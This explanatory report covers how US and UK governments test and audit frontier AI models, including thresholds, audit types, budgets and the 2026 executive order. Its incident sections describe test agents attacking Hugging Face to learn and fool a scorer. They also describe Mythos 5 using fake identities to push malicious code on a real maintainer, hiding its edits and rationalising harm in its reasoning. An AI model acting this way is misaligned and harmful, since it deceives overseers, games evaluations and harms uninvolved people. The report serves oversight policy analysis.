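# Government safety testing and auditing of new frontier AI models: how programmes are designed and paid for

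## What testing and auditing a frontier model means

In government safety testing of frontier AI, a public body, or a private one acting under its authority, examines the most capable AI models for abilities and weaknesses that could cause deaths or damage on a large scale. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have an office for this work. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets access to models only when developers agree, and Congress is considering bills that would make testing or auditing compulsory. Testing and auditing are very different activities. An engineer testing a chatbot might try to get it to produce an attack plan, while an auditor might read the minutes of a safety committee and never use the chatbot.

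### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than twelve months behind the best. This definition is close to what people worry about, but the threshold changes whenever somebody releases a better model, and a company cannot be sure in advance whether a new model will meet it. Legislators have mostly preferred cruder measures that they can write into a statute, such as a developer's revenue, its spending and, above all, the computing power used in training.

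Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which developers above a set number face more scrutiny than developers below it.

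The EU AI Act's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations. Several of the American state laws and bills that the Washington think tank CSIS compared in *Toward a Federal Framework* use 10^26, ten times as much, usually with a revenue test alongside. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, about 4.6×10^26. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that a training run would cost roughly $10 million at the lower threshold and $104 million at the higher, at March 2024 hardware costs. Neither is a large undertaking any more. GPT-4's training lasted 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs in a month.

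A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with a range of roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A testing office with a budget for five models a year would have to raise the threshold, find more money or choose which models to test.

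Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Grok 4 had the largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its key figures, at about 5×10^26, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer each time it runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists no regime that imposes a duty based on this extra computing. Regulators also have little way to check compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they rely on what developers report, and outside estimates are rough. When Epoch's researchers inferred training compute from a model's test scores, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, while CSIS, also drawing on Epoch's data,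 puts it above 10^26. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the law applies to a model near the threshold. Thresholds still work as a first screen, and *Beyond Training* keeps them in that role.

### The dangers that programmes target

All the American state bills in the CSIS comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model might commit with little human control. Most also include loss of control over the AI. Under the current bills, an outcome is catastrophic once it causes 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

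In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that examiners test for a slightly different list of risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The biological worry is mostly that a model might teach an untrained person to get past the steps where amateurs fail. In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Loss of control means that a system pursues a goal in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. Automated research is an indirect danger, because a model that does the work of AI researchers could bring about the other three sooner and leave less time to test for them.

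The evidence for these is uneven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers doubled roughly every month in autumn 2026, which shows heavy use but does not measure how much faster the research went. Epoch AI's polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but a household survey is poorly suited to detecting the rare, very large attack that the bills address.

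### Kinds of examination

Suppose that a company called Calder has trained a model called Heron. Both are invented.

A capability evaluation tests what Heron can do. The testers want to see it at its strongest, so they ask for what Brundage and colleagues call a low-mitigation variant, a version with few or no protections. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for an inability. They find that Heron adds little to what a biology student could find in a library, but breaks into practice computer networks about as well as a skilled professional. Whether these results are a problem depends on a rule about what such scores require. Calder sets such rules in its safety framework, the company's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework allows Calder to release a model this good at hacking only behind a filter that blocks requests for attacks.

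In a safeguard test, the examiners take the version that customers will use, with every protection on, and try to get past those protections as an attacker would. The filter blocks their plain requests. But when they split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, Calder doesn't notice, so Heron fails the test. Such tests have been less common than capability evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found little outside work on whether protections are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. They also note a practical problem, which is that a tester with special access from the company is no longer in the position of an ordinary attacker trying to evade its monitoring.

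A compliance audit checks whether Calder keeps its own promises. The auditor lists the commitments in the framework and searches test logs, board minutes and staff interviews for evidence that Calder kept each one. Calder passes because it repeated the hacking test every six months, installed a filter and reported the results to its board, as it had promised. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three methods. A reviewer can apply the framework as written, break it into separate controls and check each one, or rate how mature each of the company's processes is. Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" when the company volunteers and keep "audit" for checks against legal duties; here "compliance audit" covers both.

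In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, whatever the company promised. Heron fails this one too. The framework required a filter but set no standard for how well it had to work, and it has no rule for Calder's own engineers, who use the unfiltered model every day. The difference between compliance and adequacy matters for policy because a law that requires only compliance audits rewards modest promises. Calder could make next year's audit easier by deleting a commitment, while a rival with stricter commitments might fail its audit and still be the safer company. But an adequacy assessor needs a standard, and for many of these risks people have not agreed on one. The result then depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, which a developer with a lot of money at stake will want to contest.

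An authority may use the results to decide whether to issue a certificate or a licence. A certificate states that a product or an organisation met a given standard at a given time. Calder could truthfully advertise a certificate of compliance even though its filter leaks, and might lose some customers without one. Brundage and colleagues would have certificates lapse as soon as their assumptions stop holding, for example when Calder connects Heron to new tools. A licence is legal permission to go ahead, so Calder could not put Heron on the market without one. Governments can also license the examiners instead of the developers. A private assessor that holds such a licence is called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

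### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and in June the White House issued an order that set up voluntary government access to new models before release. In July a test went wrong at OpenAI, which was evaluating the hacking skill of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an internal research prototype with certain safeguards off. The agents, copies of the models working by themselves on separate tasks, were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the independent evaluator METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging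 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. The prototype, which did most of the damage, was never intended for release.

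### What to ask of every programme

Programmes differ in which developers they cover, what triggers an examination, what the examiner sees, who the examiner is, what happens after a bad result, and who pays.

A programme needs more than a numerical threshold to decide which models to cover. A low threshold makes small companies pay for audits that their models do not warrant, while a high one leaves some dangerous models unaudited. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking skill of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A programme that holds back a closed model may therefore delay public access to such skill by only those months, unless it also covers the developers of open-weight models.

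An examination can begin with a large training run, with internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company), with public release, or on a fixed date. Release is the easiest to identify, but a rule tied to it would have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, and would miss any model that a company keeps for its own researchers. A rule tied to internal deployment might also have come too late for the prototype, since OpenAI was still evaluating it. Fixed dates suit matters that change slowly, such as who reports to whom. Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every twelve months for companies that want more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews with extra ones after major releases or incidents, and with continuous automated monitoring in between.

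An examiner's access ranges from the interface customers use ("black-box") to the model's internal workings and weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned ("white-box"). Compliance and adequacy work also requires documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice at the first level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. They consider the top two levels, where an auditor could eventually rule out deliberate deception, not yet feasible. Companies have a fair reason to limit access, because every outsider who has it is another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

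When access is voluntary, the company also decides what is investigated. OpenAI gave METR's investigators unusually generous access, with six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope, which, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings and report no important redactions beyond those they flag, but they acknowledge that, while drafting, they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

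The examiner may be a government agency, a private firm licensed by the government, or a firm the developer chooses. Homewood and colleagues consider accountants, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI evaluators, and for anything beyond a minimal review they would pair a large accounting firm with people who know the technology. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. They favour private auditors, partly because firms can pay more and grow faster than agencies, and partly because spreading the work among several organisations makes a politically motivated investigation less likely.

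A bad result may lead to nothing, a published report, a fine or a halt. For voluntary reviews, Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from no delay to a delay until the company complies in every area. Even their most comprehensive package would only delay certain actions until the company complies in the key areas. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as it can ground an aircraft, but only for the four risks he names and with protections against political favouritism. In this report, "blocking power" means legal authority of this sort. It makes the earlier answers matter more, because a mistaken test could then cost a developer a great deal of money instead of just causing embarrassment.

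The money can come from an appropriation, which the legislature votes from general taxation; from a user fee, which a company pays for the particular review or licence it receives; or from a levy, which spreads the cost across the industry without tying it to any one review. A developer can also hire its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may end up giving approval without proper scrutiny, and they mention that insurers, who have a direct interest in an accurate answer, could pay instead. They do not recommend any funding arrangement, because so few studies have compared them. An auditor that takes no fee can still receive something of value from the developer. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the July investigation but accepted free use of the company's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

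## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and voluntary review

CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It has no legal power over developers and works by agreement with them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which are compulsory, against two Anthropic models already on the market.

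### From safety institute to testing centre

The Commerce Department created the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

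Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the institute, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The new mandate put more weight on security risks and foreign models. CAISI kept its two existing testing agreements but renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and in May 2026 it announced the three others.

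The office has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months, without a public explanation. Quartz (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

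Control has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries that account, also reports critics' worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money.

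By October the office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This fits Trump's instruction that agencies should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Most writing about the office uses the older name.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

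The newer agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models in classified settings, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) presents as the main result of the renegotiation. The programme had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to *CAISI Adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI to Pre-Deployment Review Program* on the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites NIST and The Hill.

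The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not mention loss of control or automated AI research, which make up half of Amodei's list, although the wording leaves room for them. CAISI also looks for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models. To get expertise that a small office cannot employ itself, it leads a task force with specialists from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes.

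Some of CAISI's other duties give it a reason to go easy on American companies when it tests their models. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, and it represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Published results would let outsiders check whether CAISI is too lenient, but in June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause its public reports while the administration put the new executive order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

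Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish as far as possible. The letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cites two published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one for how Chinese models compare with American ones in capability and the other for the significant security weaknesses that CAISI found. The pause does not seem to have been total, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, published on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If the pause exempts Chinese models, a business choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read the government's criticisms of only the Chinese one.

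### Staff and money

CAISI's budget keeps its staff small. For the 2026 fiscal year it got $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of the House of Representatives hosted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives these figures. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million. If a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, as IFP assumes, the $10 million for 2026 would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing.

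The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million for the centre, with $11 million in base funding and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In November, more than a month into that fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

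IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. The largest item, at $24.6 million, is designing tests and standards, and running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. With $26 million, close to what the president requested, CAISI could run core tests on new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. IFP is arguing for a bigger office and based its estimate partly on staffing at similar bodies, so the total is best taken as a rough guide. The view that CAISI needs more money is less controversial. Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported, and a draft bill that Tech Jacks Solutions describes would authorise $100 million a year.

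### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

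The scheme begins with a classified test of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop the benchmarks. After consulting the White House and CISA, the NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's trade secrets. The company and the government then together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

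The order places the 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, which could be well before the public release that news reports often cite. Anthropic, for instance, at first gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Under the order, the government would have its 30 days with a model like that before those organisations received it.

The order's threshold depends on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute, so a model should not qualify merely for being large. But the benchmarks are classified, so a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify, and the public cannot check which models did. The designation also does not cover biological or chemical weapons risks. Assessing those remains the job of CAISI, which the order does not mention. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role under the order, through NIST's director.

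A company that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, and a bad result does not stop a release. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will get.

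### The August framework and the September accord

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said that the administration had settled the details of the tests, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report results. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and cited a report that OpenAI and Google were also invited. These invitations do not show that any of the companies agreed to take the tests. As of 10 September, the White House had not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The strongest public evidence of who takes part in federal testing is therefore still the list of five companies with CAISI agreements, which are separate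 from the framework.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a third voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI systems broke into other companies' computers. Under the commitment, each of the six companies promises to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

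Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. The accord does at least cover companies' internal controls, which an examination tied to a model's release can miss. It also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

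### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

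The government seems to have been concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, from a narrow one, which works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique in this case as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

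Anthropic objected to both the standard and the procedure. It believes no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would in effect halt all new frontier releases. It also pointed out that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied its evidence only orally. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

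This account comes only from Anthropic, whose product reached hundreds of millions of people. Officials may have known something that they did not tell the company. But if Anthropic described the finding correctly, it is hard to see what the directive protected, since the same skill was available from a competitor. The episode also shows that a safeguard test needs a rule for how large a leak is too large, because without a published standard Anthropic had nothing against which to contest the decision.

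The company complied that evening, called the directive a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It did not dispute that the government should have blocking power, but asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Whether the government regularly blocks releases

ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. There is much stronger evidence that the criteria are unspecified than that the administration prevents releases regularly. The benchmarks are classified, the White House was still withholding the August framework in September, and Anthropic got no written explanation in June.

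The June directive is the only clear case of intervention in the news coverage and in the Congressional Research Service's account, and it removed models that were already public. A July Straight Arrow News article on the administration's actions towards AI companies also lists the Pentagon's effective blacklisting of Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That was heavy pressure, but it did not stop a release. The article also describes several proposals to restrict Chinese models, which officials had considered and shelved. Private pressure during an unpublished review might leave no public record, and ARI may know of cases that reporters do not. But the public evidence documents only one intervention, which is not enough to support the claim that they happen regularly.

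### The argument over voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review care most about speed. A draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, and the final version allows 30 days. Ninety days is about half the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones in hacking skill, as measured by Epoch AI.

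Delaying releases could also send customers to competitors whose releases American examiners cannot delay. Straight Arrow News cites data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many different models. Chinese models' weekly share of American use there had stayed above 30 per cent since February 2026, against an average of 11 per cent a year earlier. The figures show that customers have alternatives, but not that testing drives them away. Price explains much of the switch, since some Chinese models cost a small fraction of what American ones do.

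A voluntary scheme is also quick to set up. The AI Safety Institute reached its first two agreements about nine months after it opened, without waiting for Congress. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that the June framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Testers who have already worked with the companies would be better placed to run a compulsory programme than an agency without that experience.

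The obvious weakness of voluntary review is that developers can refuse it, and a company with a worrying model has the strongest reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government draws its criteria too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. The framework also does not readily cover models that their developers never plan to release. For example, the government would have seen the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI had volunteered it.

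The scheme gives a cooperative company little protection either. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still had to withdraw the model within hours of receiving a letter. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation brings them no benefit, or that refusing this government is riskier than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration's contradictory impulses on regulation and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight. A licensing law could also be abused, but it would normally give a company written reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it.

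The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Its proposal would keep the scheme voluntary but add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and have NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres depend on government money rather than developers' money, and several already work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Their reviews would also take up some of the 30 days.

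## The UK AI Security Institute, a tester funded by the taxpayer

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, also by agreement with developers, but it has more money and publishes more about how it tests. Its papers describe its evaluations in detail, including a test in July 2026 in which a model attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

### Status, money and staff

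Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

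The institute is a government office, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. It has been a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but in July 2026 a minister announced that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Two months later, the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Testers who work close to the prime minister can get a warning to the right people quickly, but the worry about political influence over CAISI's findings applies to the institute too.

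The institute's money comes from an appropriation. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period this sum covers, so it cannot be treated as a yearly budget. The Associated Press's comparison of the institute with CAISI implies that the institute spends about $80 million a year.

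The government still has a financial tie to the industry, even though taxpayers fund the institute. The same Treasury package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government will be accepting a large gift from two companies whose products it tests, and ministers might find a very critical report awkward.

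In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff at the institute, over three times as many people as CAISI's 2026 appropriation could pay for. On an older recruitment page, AISI put the number at just over 30 and promised applicants "substantial" computing resources and priority access to leading models. The institute also maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so outsiders can use some of the same tools.

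### What developers let the institute see

By spring 2026 the institute had agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT. It receives some models before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute has also tested unfinished versions of Anthropic's models for signs that they would sabotage safety research if the company used them internally as research assistants. AISI describes this work as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic.

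The institute has more access to models than a customer does. As a trusted partner, it can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with cyberattacks. In its most detailed recent study, its researchers also read each model's full chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

But a developer can release a model without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Only American organisations vetted the model, and Anthropic initially supplied it only to American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability.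 Most frontier developers are American, so British testers may need the US government's cooperation as well as the developer's.

### The test that went wrong

A capability evaluation starts from a threat. In July 2026 the institute was studying the risk that someone might use a model to break into computer networks. Its testers used two cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. They gave an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and left it to work through many steps alone. The exercise compared a new range with an existing one and took 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.

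To see the most the models could do, the testers turned off the cyber classifiers and let the agents use the open internet, as a human attacker would. They allowed internet access partly so that the agents could download tools. Both choices were common practice, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It had looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the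 alert.

A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, about a fifth of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

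The testers had given the agents an internet connection, so the agents got online without breaking out of their enclosure. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake does not explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

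AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the form it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models, because Anthropic supplies it only to invited organisations but without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The institute then built a second evaluation around the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow each step.

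The threat this time was the model's own conduct. In July Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have taken them for characters in the exercise. If that was a reasonable mistake, the test's design would be largely to blame. But if the model kept attacking when it had good evidence that the targets were real, it might do the same when working for a customer.

The researchers had access to the full chain of thought of every model in the study, and cyber classifiers were off throughout. They also had the transcripts from July.

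The researchers built the task from the incident. An agent on a long job periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts to it. Some of these hinted, and others stated outright, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the response to each action, so none of the model's actions could reach anyone. In separate sessions, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within bounds and whether it would hurt a real person.

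With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers note that an operator would normally put such an order in the model's instructions, where it might have had more effect.

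Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models, all Anthropic's.

The researchers classified both what each model did and what it wrote while doing it. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments and counted how often each model used them. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model, and all of them led to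 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning". This is a problem for anyone who reads a model's thoughts to catch bad behaviour, because the text contains an excuse for it.

One incident could be a fluke, so the team also wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge, and the team measured whether it would attack software belonging to people outside the challenge. Other models also did this in a range of scenarios, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

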